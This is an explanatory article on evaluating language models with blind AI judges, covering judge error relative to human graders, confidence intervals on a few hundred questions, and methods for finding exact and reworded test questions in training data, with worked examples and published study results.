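# Scoring language models with blind AI judges: keeping test questions out of training data, checking the judge against people, and confidence intervals on a few hundred questions

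## What a blind judge's score measures and how it can be wrong

Blind judging by AI is a way to measure how well a language model answers questions. An evaluator sets aside a held-out set of questions, usually a few hundred, and keeps them out of the model's training data. The model answers them, and a second language model, the judge, marks the answers. The judging is blind if the judge's prompt doesn't include the name of the model that wrote the answer or any other sign of where the answer came from. The reported score is the percentage of answers the judge passed, often with a margin of error.

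The judge needs something to mark by, such as a reference answer (a correct answer that the evaluator supplies) or a rubric. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. Keeping the questions secret can require special testing arrangements. In July, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, announced a testing programme in which outside parties submit original data and the models run in a sealed environment, so that no developer can train on the test.

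The practice took its present form with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared chat assistants on open-ended requests, where no simple program can check the reply and human graders are slow and expensive. The paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put the same question to two anonymous models and voted for the better reply before seeing the names. On MT-Bench, the judge GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with expert graders in 85% of the comparisons where neither called a tie, while two experts agreed with each other in 81%. These raw rates include agreement by chance, and they drop to 66% and 63% when ties are counted. Still, GPT-4 agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, which was a strong argument for using it in their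 place. It was also cheap to run on thousands of answers and gave a written reason for each verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes judging by models as the dominant way to evaluate language models.

### Marking singly, in pairs, and against a reference

A judge can mark answers one at a time, or it can compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Single marking gives each model its own score, while pairwise judging gives a win rate against some opponent. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but Zheng and colleagues noted that a direct comparison may catch differences too small to show up in single marks.

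There is good evidence for that advantage. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compares the two methods on a reliability scale where 1 means that the scores separate the systems without error. Single scores on a generic rubric could not rise above 0.623, however many questions the judge marked. A judge choosing between pairs reached 0.93 with only 24 questions, provided it saw each pair in both orders. (Without that precaution, the order of presentation added a bias larger than the typical difference between two systems.)

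But a judge that has to choose between two answers will also choose for poor reasons. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), irrelevant features that the judge favoured flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of single scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges scored two sets of answers separately. The sets' scores differed by 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other, too little to distinguish from chance. When asked to choose, the same judges still picked winners, and on many questions the winner changed when the comparison was repeated.

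For questions that have a right answer, single marking is probably better. A win rate cannot show how often a model is right, since one model can beat another on most questions while both are wrong. *Ask Which, Not How Good* reports a low ceiling for a generic quality score, which may not apply to the narrower task of marking pass or fail against a known answer.

Seeing that known answer can make the judge much more accurate. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with two models' answers shown in both orders, for 20 trials. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. With a reference solution in the prompt, it failed in only 3. The reference was GPT-4's own solution, written before it saw the models' answers, so the improvement came from having a fixed solution to compare them with.

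Twenty trials are few, but *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found the same pattern on 500 pairs. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers the judge passes and the share of wrong answers it fails, so guessing scores 0.5. The judge scored 0.919 with the reference answer and 0.645 with neither the reference nor the source material. Part of the gain came from the test's correct answers repeating the reference. On FRANK, a collection of news summaries, the reference did not help. The judge scored 0.552 with one reference summary and 0.565 with no evidence. An accurate summary can include facts that another accurate summary leaves out, and the judge treated sentences containing such facts as errors.

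The choice of prompt affects the direction of the judge's mistakes as well as their number. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges tend to pass wrong answers when given no reference, and mark down correct answers that the reference omits when given only a reference. Judges also sometimes ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes experiments that replaced the correct name in the reference with a wrong one, and judges often relied on what they had learned in training instead. This is harmless when the reference and the training agree, but a real problem for questions about recent or surprising facts.

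### Two models and 300 questions

Suppose an evaluator has 300 held-out questions and two models, A and B. Both models answer every question, and a blind judge marks each answer singly as a pass or a fail. It passes 198 of A's answers (66%) and 216 of B's (72%). Because both models faced the same questions, the evaluator can also cross the two sets of marks:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
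| A passes | 177 | 21 | 198 |
| A fails | 39 | 63 | 102 |
| Total | 216 | 84 | 300 |

The models get different marks on only 60 questions. B gets the better mark on 39 of them and A on 21. The evaluator also draws 100 of the 300 questions at random and has people mark both models' answers. Those 200 answers are the human-labelled sample, and an answer counts as correct if people would pass it.

The judge scored B six percentage points higher than A. Whether that shows B is better, and by how much, depends on what the six points are supposed to measure.

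The 300 questions are a sample from a target population, which is everything the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about, such as all the questions of this kind that users might ask. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating an evaluation's questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinite population, since the aim is to measure a skill rather than performance on those particular questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Anyone choosing between A and B for future use wants generalized accuracy. It carries more uncertainty because a different set of questions would have given a different result, and NIST found pairs of models that may differ clearly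 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

A confidence interval is a range around the score, computed from the sample by a rule that should catch the population's true value in a stated share of samples, such as 95 of every 100 for a 95% interval. The usual rule gives about 61% to 71% for A and 67% to 77% for B. Coverage is how often the interval actually contains the true value, and it can be lower than the stated share. In simulations reported in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), one common type of 95% interval contained the true value 92% to 94% of the time. Coverage can fall much further when the marks themselves are wrong.

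### Three kinds of error

Contamination, judge error and sampling error can each put distance between B's 72% and the truth, and each needs its own cure.

Contamination is the presence in training data of held-out questions, their answers or equivalents of them, including close variants. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that existing checks remain weak against paraphrases. Suppose 30 of the 300 questions leaked into B's training data, and B passes all 30 when it would have passed 18 unaided. The leak adds 12 passes, which is four points of B's six-point lead. B's answers to the leaked questions are correct, so the judge is right to pass them, and human graders would too. But B's score on them overstates how well it would do on similar questions that hadn't leaked. Better marking can't fix this, so the evaluator has to search the training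 data for the questions or write new ones.

Judge error is the difference between the judge's marks and the marks people would give. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, compared the marks a judge gave GPT-4o's answers with the marks people gave them. The two agreed on 88.3% of answers, but the judge was stricter in almost all the disagreements. For 10.8% of all answers, people gave a pass and the judge gave a fail, and the reverse happened for only 0.9%. As a result, the judge's score was about 62% and the human score was 72%. The judge tended to fail answers that were consistent with the facts but less specific than it required, while people would have accepted them.

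A lenient judge errs in the other direction, by an amount that depends on how good the model is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work with a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are correct, this judge rightly passes 45% of all answers and wrongly passes another 15%, for a score of 60%. If 90% are correct, the score is 81% plus 3%, or 84%. The judge therefore overrates weak models and underrates strong ones, shrinking a true gap of 40 points to 24.

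At those rates, B's six-point lead in the judge's marks would correspond to a true lead of ten points, but only if the judge is equally accurate on both models. It may not be, for example because judges can favour their own writing. Schultzberg gives an example in which a small difference in the judge's accuracy reverses the result. An old version of a system is right 63% of the time and a new version 65%. The judge fails 95% of wrong answers from either version, but it passes 90% of the old version's correct answers and only 87% of the new version's. The old version then scores 58.55% and the new one 58.30%, so a real gain of two points appears as a loss of 0.25 points.

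Repeating the judging does not remove this kind of error. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found two that gave nearly identical verdicts from one run to the next but strongly favored answers in one position. Averaging over several judges helps only where their mistakes differ. Correcting the error requires having people mark some of the same answers, measuring how the judge's marks differ from theirs, and adjusting for the difference. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines instead treat the judge's marks as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as varying the prompt, that don't account for the judge's uncertainty.

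Sampling error arises from chance in which questions are drawn. Another 300 questions from the same population would include a few more that suit A, or a few more that suit B. The models' answers also vary by chance, and Miller shows that having a model answer each question several times reduces this variation. Only adding questions reduces the variation that comes from the choice of questions, and halving the width of the interval takes four times as many.

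This is also the only error that an ordinary confidence interval measures. The usual formula uses only the number of questions and the share of passes, so it doesn't account for leaked questions or judge mistakes. If a tenth of a 3,000-question set leaked to B with the same effect as before, B would still gain four points, but the interval would be about a third as wide. Adding questions also leaves judge error unchanged while narrowing the interval around the judge's score. Suppose the figures from *Beyond Case Law* held for a whole population of answers, with people passing 72% and the judge 62.1%. A 95% interval around the judge's score would contain the human figure about 47% of the time with 100 questions, about 6% of the time with 300, and practically never with 1,200.

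## Splitting off the test questions and removing copied text from training data

An evaluator who controls the training data has to decide which questions to hold back from it. Drawing them at random works if different people wrote the questions independently, but not if the questions come in families. Ten questions about the same document rely on the same facts, and a hundred puzzles from one program have the same solution method. A random draw puts members of each family in both the training data and the test, so the model trains on near-copies of test questions.

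### Splitting by group

Suppose the 300 questions for models A and B came from a generator that filled each of 100 templates with new names and numbers 30 times. If the evaluator draws 300 of these 3,000 questions at random and trains on the rest, the training data will contain, on average, 26 of the 29 other versions of each test question. No test question appears there word for word, but the problems aren't new to a model that has practised so many versions of them.

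The remedy is to split the data by group instead of by question. A group is everything that came from one source document, template or seed question, and all of it goes into either the training set or the test set. This is easiest if the evaluator divides the sources before generating any questions. If the dataset already exists, the evaluator labels each question with its sources, merges any groups that share a question, and draws whole groups at random until the test set is large enough. If a single generator wrote all the questions, no split can show how a model does on questions from elsewhere, and measuring that requires test questions from a different source.

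Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much training on some of a test's questions raises scores on the rest. They randomly split three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on exact copies of the questions in one half, with worked solutions from a stronger model. On MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, it rose by 11.5 points on the half used in training and 6.5 on the other. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, it rose by 17 and 9 points respectively. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve.

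Those related benchmarks were rough comparisons (the one for ZebraLogic consists of science questions), so the model may have learned something real about logic puzzles. The gain on the unseen half is fair if the score is meant to measure performance on puzzles of exactly this kind, but misleading if it is meant to measure logical reasoning in general.

Group-wise splitting can leave the test set with too few kinds of problem. Ten whole templates would supply 300 questions but cover only ten kinds of problem, and the score would depend heavily on which ten were drawn. Holding out many groups and using a few questions from each is better, even though the remaining questions in those groups go unused.

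### Deleting training text or deleting questions

Evaluators don't control most training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lists three ways test questions get into training data: web pages that quote them, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include test splits. When a search finds a copy, either the training text or the test question can be deleted.

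Deleting copied text from the training data leaves the test intact and removes very little data. In *K2-Horizon*, contaminated documents made up at most 0.026% of any dataset. The deletion has to happen before training, because if a copy turns up later, the developer must train again or accept the leak. Whoever runs the search also needs the questions, which is awkward if the test is supposed to be secret from the developer. A partial solution is to hand over hashes, short codes computed from each n-gram, since matching works on hashes as well as on text.

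Anyone who can search the training data can still delete leaked questions from the test after training. Going from 300 questions to 270 widens the confidence interval by about 5%, and it can also change the difficulty of the test. In the earlier example, 30 leaked questions raised B's score from 68% to 72%. Dropping them leaves 186 passes on 270 questions, or 68.9%, which is slightly above 68% because the leaked questions were harder than average for B. The evaluator has to drop the same questions for A so that both models are scored on the same test.

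Deleting only the leaked questions may not be enough either. In the ZebraLogic experiment, the model improved even on puzzles it had never seen, so if several questions in a group have leaked, the whole group should be deleted.

### Searching for copied text

The usual method is to search for n-grams that appear in both a test question and a training document. The details vary, but the steps are roughly as follows.

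1. Normalise both texts in the same way, so that differences in typography don't hide a copy. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, convert variant Unicode characters to a standard form and put everything in lower case.
2. Split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nguyen and colleagues also drop very common English words at this point.
3. Build an index of every n-gram in the test questions, with a note of which question each came from. A 28-word question contains 21 different runs of 8 words, so 300 such questions give about 6,300 entries. If the benchmark also has a public training split, remove the n-grams that occur there, as Nguyen and colleagues do.
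4. Scan the training data, forming n-grams from each document by the same procedure and looking them up in the index.
5. Apply a threshold. This can be a single shared n-gram, a minimum number of them, or a minimum share of the question or the document.
6. Read a sample of the hits, especially those close to the threshold, and adjust it if too many are accidental.
7. Remove the document or the question, and keep a log of what went and why.

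The K2 Team deletes the whole document when it contains a match. The software in NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination/Deduplication* can instead remove only the matching n-gram and split the document there. This keeps more of the training text, but may leave in a worked solution that follows the question.

### One question, matched at two lengths

An example test question is "A baker packs 84 rolls into boxes of 6 and sells each box for 5 pounds. How much money does the baker take if every box is sold?" It has 28 words, which give 21 8-grams and 16 13-grams. A web page that quotes the question in full contains all of them, so any n-gram search will find the page.

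Suppose a training item has the same question with "cartons" for "boxes" and "carton" for "box". The longest unchanged run is 12 words, "for 5 pounds how much money does the baker take if every". It contains five 8-grams but no 13-gram, so changing one noun is enough to make a 13-gram search miss the item. If "cash" also replaces "money", no unchanged run is longer than six words and an 8-gram search misses the item too, even though the answer is still 70 pounds.

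Comparing the two texts as strings of characters would still catch this version, because about 86% of the characters remain in the same order. It would miss a thorough rewrite, such as "Rolls go six to a carton at a bakery, and a carton costs £5. What does the shop earn from 84 rolls?"

The threshold matters as much as the length of the n-gram. With only the cartons changed, the matching 8-grams cover 12 of the 28 words, or 43%. A rule that removes anything with one shared 8-gram would catch this item, but one that requires half the words to match would miss it.

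A question of fewer than 13 tokens has no 13-gram, so a 13-gram search can't find it even if the training data contains it verbatim. An exact search for the question's full text finds these copies.

### Published recipes

According to Spiesberger and colleagues, OpenAI looked for overlapping 13-grams for GPT-3 (2020) and matching 50-character substrings for GPT-4 (2023). Later developers have followed this approach but haven't agreed on a match length. In their survey of nine model releases, the stated n-gram lengths ranged from 10 for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5.

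Few developers report how often their filter is wrong. An exception is Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, who built the OpenThoughts training sets. They discard a training item if it has one 13-gram in common with a test question or if the two texts are at least 75% similar. The similarity is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

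where the longest common subsequence is the longest series of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The two rules complement each other. Character similarity finds a question with a few changed words, but it is useless for a question inside a long page, since the page's length goes into the denominator. The 13-gram rule finds the question inside the page.

To test the filter, Guha and colleagues made 3,092 contaminated items from questions in three benchmarks. Some were exact copies. In others they put the question inside a longer request, replaced several words and numerical expressions with equivalents, or changed the punctuation and sentence order. They also wrote 3,000 original questions as clean items. The filter missed 12 of the contaminated items and discarded 1.4% of the clean ones.

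These rates probably overstate how well the filtering would work on real training data. Guha and colleagues tuned the thresholds on the same test set, and newly written questions are less likely to contain stock phrases than real training data. The alterations were also fairly light. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried published filters on reworded duplicates from real training data, none removed more than 6.5% of them. The design is still worth copying, because an evaluator can make a similar set from the 300 questions in an afternoon and learn what a given threshold misses.

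Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, check the training data of Foundation-Sec, a cybersecurity model from Cisco, for test questions. They search for exact copies, then slide an 8-gram window over the text and flag a question if more than half its tokens line up with a passage of training data. They ran both checks on Open-Platypus, a public dataset whose makers disclosed that it contains problems from the MATH benchmark. Exact matching found 97.8% of the benchmark there, but the n-gram rule found only 42.8%, even though it should also flag verbatim copies. The gap may come from how the search retrieves and splits the training text, and the team notes that results are sensitive to such settings. A looser matching rule can therefore miss copies that exact matching finds, and exact matching takes little enough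 compute to run alongside it.

*K2-Horizon* has the most elaborate of these recipes. It starts from decon, an open tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Decon's documentation shows a run with 5-token n-grams and a threshold of 0.8. The K2 Team uses 8-token n-grams for questions, so a match needs a longer overlap. When the scan finds a match, it extends it token by token and scores the overlap, giving rare n-grams more weight and requiring short questions to match more closely. The team removes any document that scores 0.85 or higher.

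The K2 Team scanned its data against 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. The first round removed 88,625 documents with 197,149 matches, most of them near-exact copies. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and its successor MMLU-Pro accounted for 84.6% of the matches. Limiting removal to those 18 is reasonable for the team's own results, but "decontaminated data" then applies only to the tests on the developer's list. A private set of 300 questions won't be on that list, so its owner needs a separate search.

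| Recipe | Unit of comparison | Rule for a match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13-grams | Overlap with a test question |
| GPT-4 | 50-character substrings | Substring found in the training text |
| OpenThoughts, by Guha and colleagues | Characters and 13-grams | 75% similarity, or one shared 13-gram |
| Foundation-Sec, by Weerawardhena and colleagues | Full text and 8-grams | Exact copy, or more than 50% of tokens aligned |
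| MixtureVitae, by Nguyen and colleagues | 13-grams without common words | At least 3 distinct hits, making up at least 0.1% of the document's 13-grams |
| *K2-Horizon* | 8-grams, extended token by token | Weighted overlap of at least 0.85 |

MinHash, a common tool for removing duplicate documents, is missing from the table, and none of the nine releases in the survey reports using it for decontamination. It quickly estimates Jaccard similarity, the number of n-grams two texts share divided by the number of distinct n-grams in the two together. This works for documents of similar length. If a 2,000-word page quotes the baker question in full, they share 16 of their 1,988 13-grams, a similarity below 1%. With a typical cut-off of 80%, MinHash would miss the copy.

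The MixtureVitae rule has a milder form of the same weakness. It measures hits as a share of the document, so a document with more than 20,000 distinct 13-grams can contain an entire question with 20 of them and still fall below the 0.1% threshold. The share of the question that appears in the document is usually a better measure for finding test questions.

### Boilerplate and shared passages

Some matches have nothing to do with the question. "Read the passage below and choose the answer that best completes the sentence" is exactly 13 words long, and a single-match rule would flag every document that contains it. False matches matter less when deleting training items, because losing 1.4% of the clean ones does little harm. An evaluator who deletes test questions instead could lose a sound one to a single accidental match anywhere in a huge corpus, so reading the matches is more important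 in that case.

Nguyen and colleagues strip known exam instructions and formatting from the index and require three distinct hits. Another approach is to ignore common n-grams. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination* gives a default limit of 10 matches. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) used NVIDIA's software and explain in *MultiSynt/MT* that only n-grams occurring fewer than 10 times in the corpus count as signs of contamination. This excludes stock phrases, but it could also miss the worst leaks, because a test question copied by 50 websites has n-grams that are too common to count. The K2 Team uses a milder version of the same idea and gives rare n-grams more weight.

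Overlap is harder to judge when a training document contains a test item's source passage but not its question. Idahl and colleagues searched about 155 million English web documents and flagged 34,969 for overlap with benchmarks. About two thirds of the matches came from one benchmark, BoolQ, which pairs yes/no questions with passages from Wikipedia. Many web pages quote Wikipedia, so most of these matches are probably copies of the passage without the question. A model trained on the passage may have some advantage, but much less than one trained on the question and its answer. Evaluators can tell these cases apart by splitting each test item into question, answer and passage, as the K2 Team does.

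Idahl and colleagues also checked whether removal made a difference by training one small model on the full data and another on the data without the flagged documents. The two scored about the same throughout training on five benchmarks, which didn't include BoolQ. This is good evidence that sparse overlap did little harm to those five scores, but we can infer little from it about a test with many matches.

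### The ZebraLogic leak in Olmo 3

Decontamination misses test questions in any data that nobody scans. Olmo 3's developers had a decontamination procedure based on 13-grams, and they reported the model's score on ZebraLogic. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, including at least 70% of the puzzles with a grid of 4 by 4 or larger. The copies were in the dataset for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

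The leak's effect on the score is less clear than the leak itself. Olmo 3 scored 18% on ZebraLogic after training on example answers, 28.4% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think the leaked puzzles probably caused the last rise of 4.5 points. That is plausible, but the previous stage added 10.4 points and they found no ZebraLogic puzzles in its data, so reinforcement learning might have added 4.5 points without the leak. Only a second run on clean data could settle this. Until then, 32.9% isn't a reliable estimate of how the model does on new puzzles.

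These were verbatim copies, which 13-gram matching is designed to find, so rewording can't explain the failure. Most likely the filter never ran on that dataset, or ran without ZebraLogic in its index. It is also possible that the puzzles share so much template text that a rule for ignoring common phrases caused the filter to skip them.

Data from later training stages deserves at least as much attention as the web text. These stages use problems with answers that a program can check, and benchmarks are a convenient source of them. In *K2-Horizon*, the highest contamination rate was in data written as reasoning problems with solutions, not in web pages. These datasets are also small. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data takes up 483 megabytes, compared with 6 terabytes for its main pretraining mix, so scanning all of it takes very little compute.

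A scan can skip a dataset without reporting an error. To catch this, an evaluator can plant a few test questions in a copy of every training file, keep the same file names, and run the full procedure on the copies. If the log doesn't list every planted question, something is wrong with the index, the threshold or the list of files.

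## Finding reworded duplicates and measuring what they do to scores

A model can learn the answer to a test question from a training item that shares almost no wording with it. One question in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list of lists into a single plain list. Spiesberger and colleagues found a training item that sets the same exercise for lists of integers, with an example and a rule for empty input. An n-gram search would miss it because the two texts have no long run of words in common. A model that has learned to solve the training exercise can also solve the test question, even though the given solutions differ. The test solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while the training solution calls itself on each inner list.

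A semantic duplicate is a training item that poses the same task as a test question in different words, so that learning to solve it is enough to solve the question. The reverse need not hold. For example, one MBPP question asks whether two lists have an element in common, and a training item asks for all the elements they have in common. The training item counts as a duplicate because solving it also answers the test question. A training item that covers only part of the test question doesn't count.

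Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model to sort 2,350 duplicates from Olmo 3's training data by form. Half duplicated MBPP questions, and the rest duplicated problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming benchmark.

| Form of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
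| Another natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem that includes the test question | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Many of these probably don't come from the test. Programming teachers often set list-flattening exercises without having seen MBPP. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways tests leak, separates direct leaks from other kinds by whether holding the benchmark out would have prevented the exposure. It would have prevented exposure to a paraphrase of a leaked question, but not to an exercise that someone else invented independently. An evaluator who has kept all 300 questions private therefore still has a reason to search for duplicates.

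### Rephrased tests in 2023

Yang, Chiang and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). They had a language model reword test questions until n-gram matching no longer flagged them, then trained small models on the reworded questions. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, a similar model for code went from 36.0% to 81.1%, above GPT-4's 67.0%.

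These are extreme cases, since the models trained on a rewritten version of the whole test, with 16 passes through the data for MMLU. They show that a filter can miss enough contamination to make a score meaningless, but not how much a few stray duplicates matter or whether scores would also rise on questions that had no duplicate.

Yang and colleagues also found reworded duplicates in real datasets. CodeAlpaca, a training set generated by an OpenAI model, contained rephrased versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems. The official training split of MATH contained versions of 79 questions from its own test split. For example, one test question asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training question asks how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

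### Searching by meaning

Yang and colleagues proposed a search in two stages, and later work has kept the basic design. The first stage uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

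which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the second stage, a language model reads the closest pairs and decides which are duplicates. For 300 questions, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Reduce each training item to its problem statement, and strip template text that recurs across the dataset. Shared boilerplate makes unrelated items look alike.
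2. Compute an embedding for every question and every training item.
3. For each question, retrieve the 50 training items with the highest cosine similarity, which gives 15,000 pairs. Add any items that an n-gram search finds, because a question quoted inside a long text may have little effect on the text's embedding.
4. Have a strong language model label each pair. The labels should distinguish a training item that includes the test task from one that covers only part of it.
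5. Have people label a random sample of the pairs, including pairs that the model didn't flag.
6. Remove the confirmed duplicates, or the questions they match, and keep the labels.

No single similarity threshold works well, so deleting everything above a fixed one is a poor substitute for the labelling model, although it would be cheaper. When Yang and colleagues compared questions from different subjects in MMLU, a threshold of 0.8 suited abstract algebra but missed rephrased sociology questions, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions. Algebra questions share vocabulary and form even when their answers have nothing in common.

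Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often pairs at different similarity levels were duplicates, using 128,408 pairs. Below a similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1% were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and above 0.8 it was between 60% and 85%, with the rest being different tasks. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small models for robots and other devices, describes a search that sends only pairs above 0.8 to a labelling model and then to human inspectors. This saves labelling, but with duplicate rates like those above, it would discard many duplicates unchecked. The right cut-off also depends on the embedding model, so an evaluator can't simply reuse a cut-off from another study.

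In *OPTIMSYN*, a study of synthetic training data by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), the embedding distance between a dataset and a test also often failed to predict how much training on the dataset would help.

### How often the labelling model is wrong

The labelling model produces both misses and false alarms, so its labels need checking before anyone relies on them. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled about 200 pairs by hand and ran their labelling model, Gemini 3 Flash, ten times on each. The error rates below are for individual categories of about 20 pairs.

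| True relation of the pair | Error | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task in other words | Miss | 0% | 3.5% |
| Training item includes the test task | Miss | 30.4% | 16.5% |
| Training item covers part of the test task | False alarm | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Shared technique only | False alarm | 0% | (not used) |
| Unrelated | False alarm | 0% | 4.5% |

The model rarely missed a plain rewording. Most of its misses were training items that required more than the test question did, where it had to detect the easier task within the harder one.

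*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a larger test of a similar search. NVIDIA mixed more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks with a similar number of clean items from the same fields. The alterations ranged from typing errors to translations and abstract restatements. The labelling model caught 87.5% of the altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It wrongly flagged only one clean item, a much lower false-alarm rate than for MBPP, perhaps because simple programming exercises resemble each other more than these benchmarks' questions do.

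A hand check has to include unflagged pairs because there are so many that even a small share of duplicates among them adds up to many misses. Suppose the labelling model flags 450 of the 15,000 pairs. People check 100 of the flagged pairs and confirm 90, which suggests about 405 real duplicates. They also check 100 of the 14,550 unflagged pairs and find two duplicates, which implies that the model missed about 290 and found only 58% of the total. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, so it makes sense to take more of the sample from unflagged pairs with high similarity, where misses are most likely, and weight the results accordingly.

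### Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of each of Olmo 3's two pretraining mixes and all the data from its three later training stages, which came to about 350 million texts. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP test question and for 76% of the 468 CodeForces problems.

The standard filters the team tested removed at most 6.5% of these duplicates. Of the nine model releases it surveyed, only Gemini 2.5's report mentions matching by meaning, and it gives no details. *K2-Horizon* states that its n-gram scan won't find paraphrased or translated questions.

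The MBPP result is robust. For 90% of its questions, the single closest training item was labelled a duplicate, and a labelling model with a false-alarm rate of about 5% couldn't produce that figure by error alone. The CodeForces result depends more on the labelling. Only 28% of the problems had a duplicate as their closest match, and the figure rose to 76% when the search considered 100 candidates per problem, which gave the model more chances for a false alarm. A model that wrongly flags 1 pair in 100 would flag at least one of 100 candidates for 63% of problems with no duplicate. Gemini made no errors on the 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand check, but 23 pairs are too few to rule out a 1% false-alarm rate. A second labelling pass over the flagged pairs reduces this concern.

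The prompt for that second pass used a rather broad criterion, though. A training problem counted if it gave "significant algorithmic insight" needed for a major part of the test problem. That may not be enough to solve the whole problem, so some of the 76% may be closer to useful practice than to duplicates.

The search undercounts duplicates in other respects. It covered 1% of the pretraining data and a limited number of candidates per question, and the labelling model missed more duplicates than it falsely identified. Duplicates of a question could be absent from the sample and still occur many times in the full corpus. If a search like this finds nothing, the evaluator can't conclude that the training data contains no duplicates.

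NVIDIA's search matched a much lower share of questions, 6.0% across 30 benchmarks, and removed 20,671 training items, about 0.09% of the post-training data. It removed only items that its labelling model classified as severe contamination, and most of the benchmarks were probably harder to duplicate by accident than MBPP's beginner exercises. The two results are compatible, since the share of questions counted as contaminated depends heavily on the definition and the benchmark.

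### Training on duplicates of half a test

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues repeated their split-half experiments with reworded duplicates instead of exact copies, again with worked solutions from a stronger model. They made the duplicates themselves, for example by generating new murder mysteries from the same logical outlines as the ones in MuSR.

The control was to train the model on real items that had high cosine similarity to the test questions but weren't duplicates of them. The table gives the change in accuracy from before this training, in percentage points, on each test and on a related benchmark.

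| Benchmark | Training items | Trained half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | New stories, same outline | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| MuSR | Similar non-duplicates | – | +2.6 | −3.2 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar non-duplicates | – | −14.0 | – |
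| MBPP | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Duplicates in Python | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |
| MBPP | Similar non-duplicates | – | +2.4 | −2.2 |

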